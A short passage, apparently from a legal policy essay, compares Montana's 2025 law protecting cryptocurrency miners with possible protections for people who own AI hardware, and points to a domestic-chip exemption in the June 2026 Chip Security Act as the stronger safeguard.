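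The Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025) restricts government more directly. It forbids local governments from keeping cryptocurrency miners out of industrial areas and largely protects people who mine at home. A court can apply that rule without weighing interests or deciding what is narrowly tailored. Legislators could write an equally plain rule for people who own AI hardware, but federal law would still take precedence.

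People worried about federal limits on home computers would therefore gain more from a short exemption in a federal law. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act has such an exemption for every chip inside the United States.
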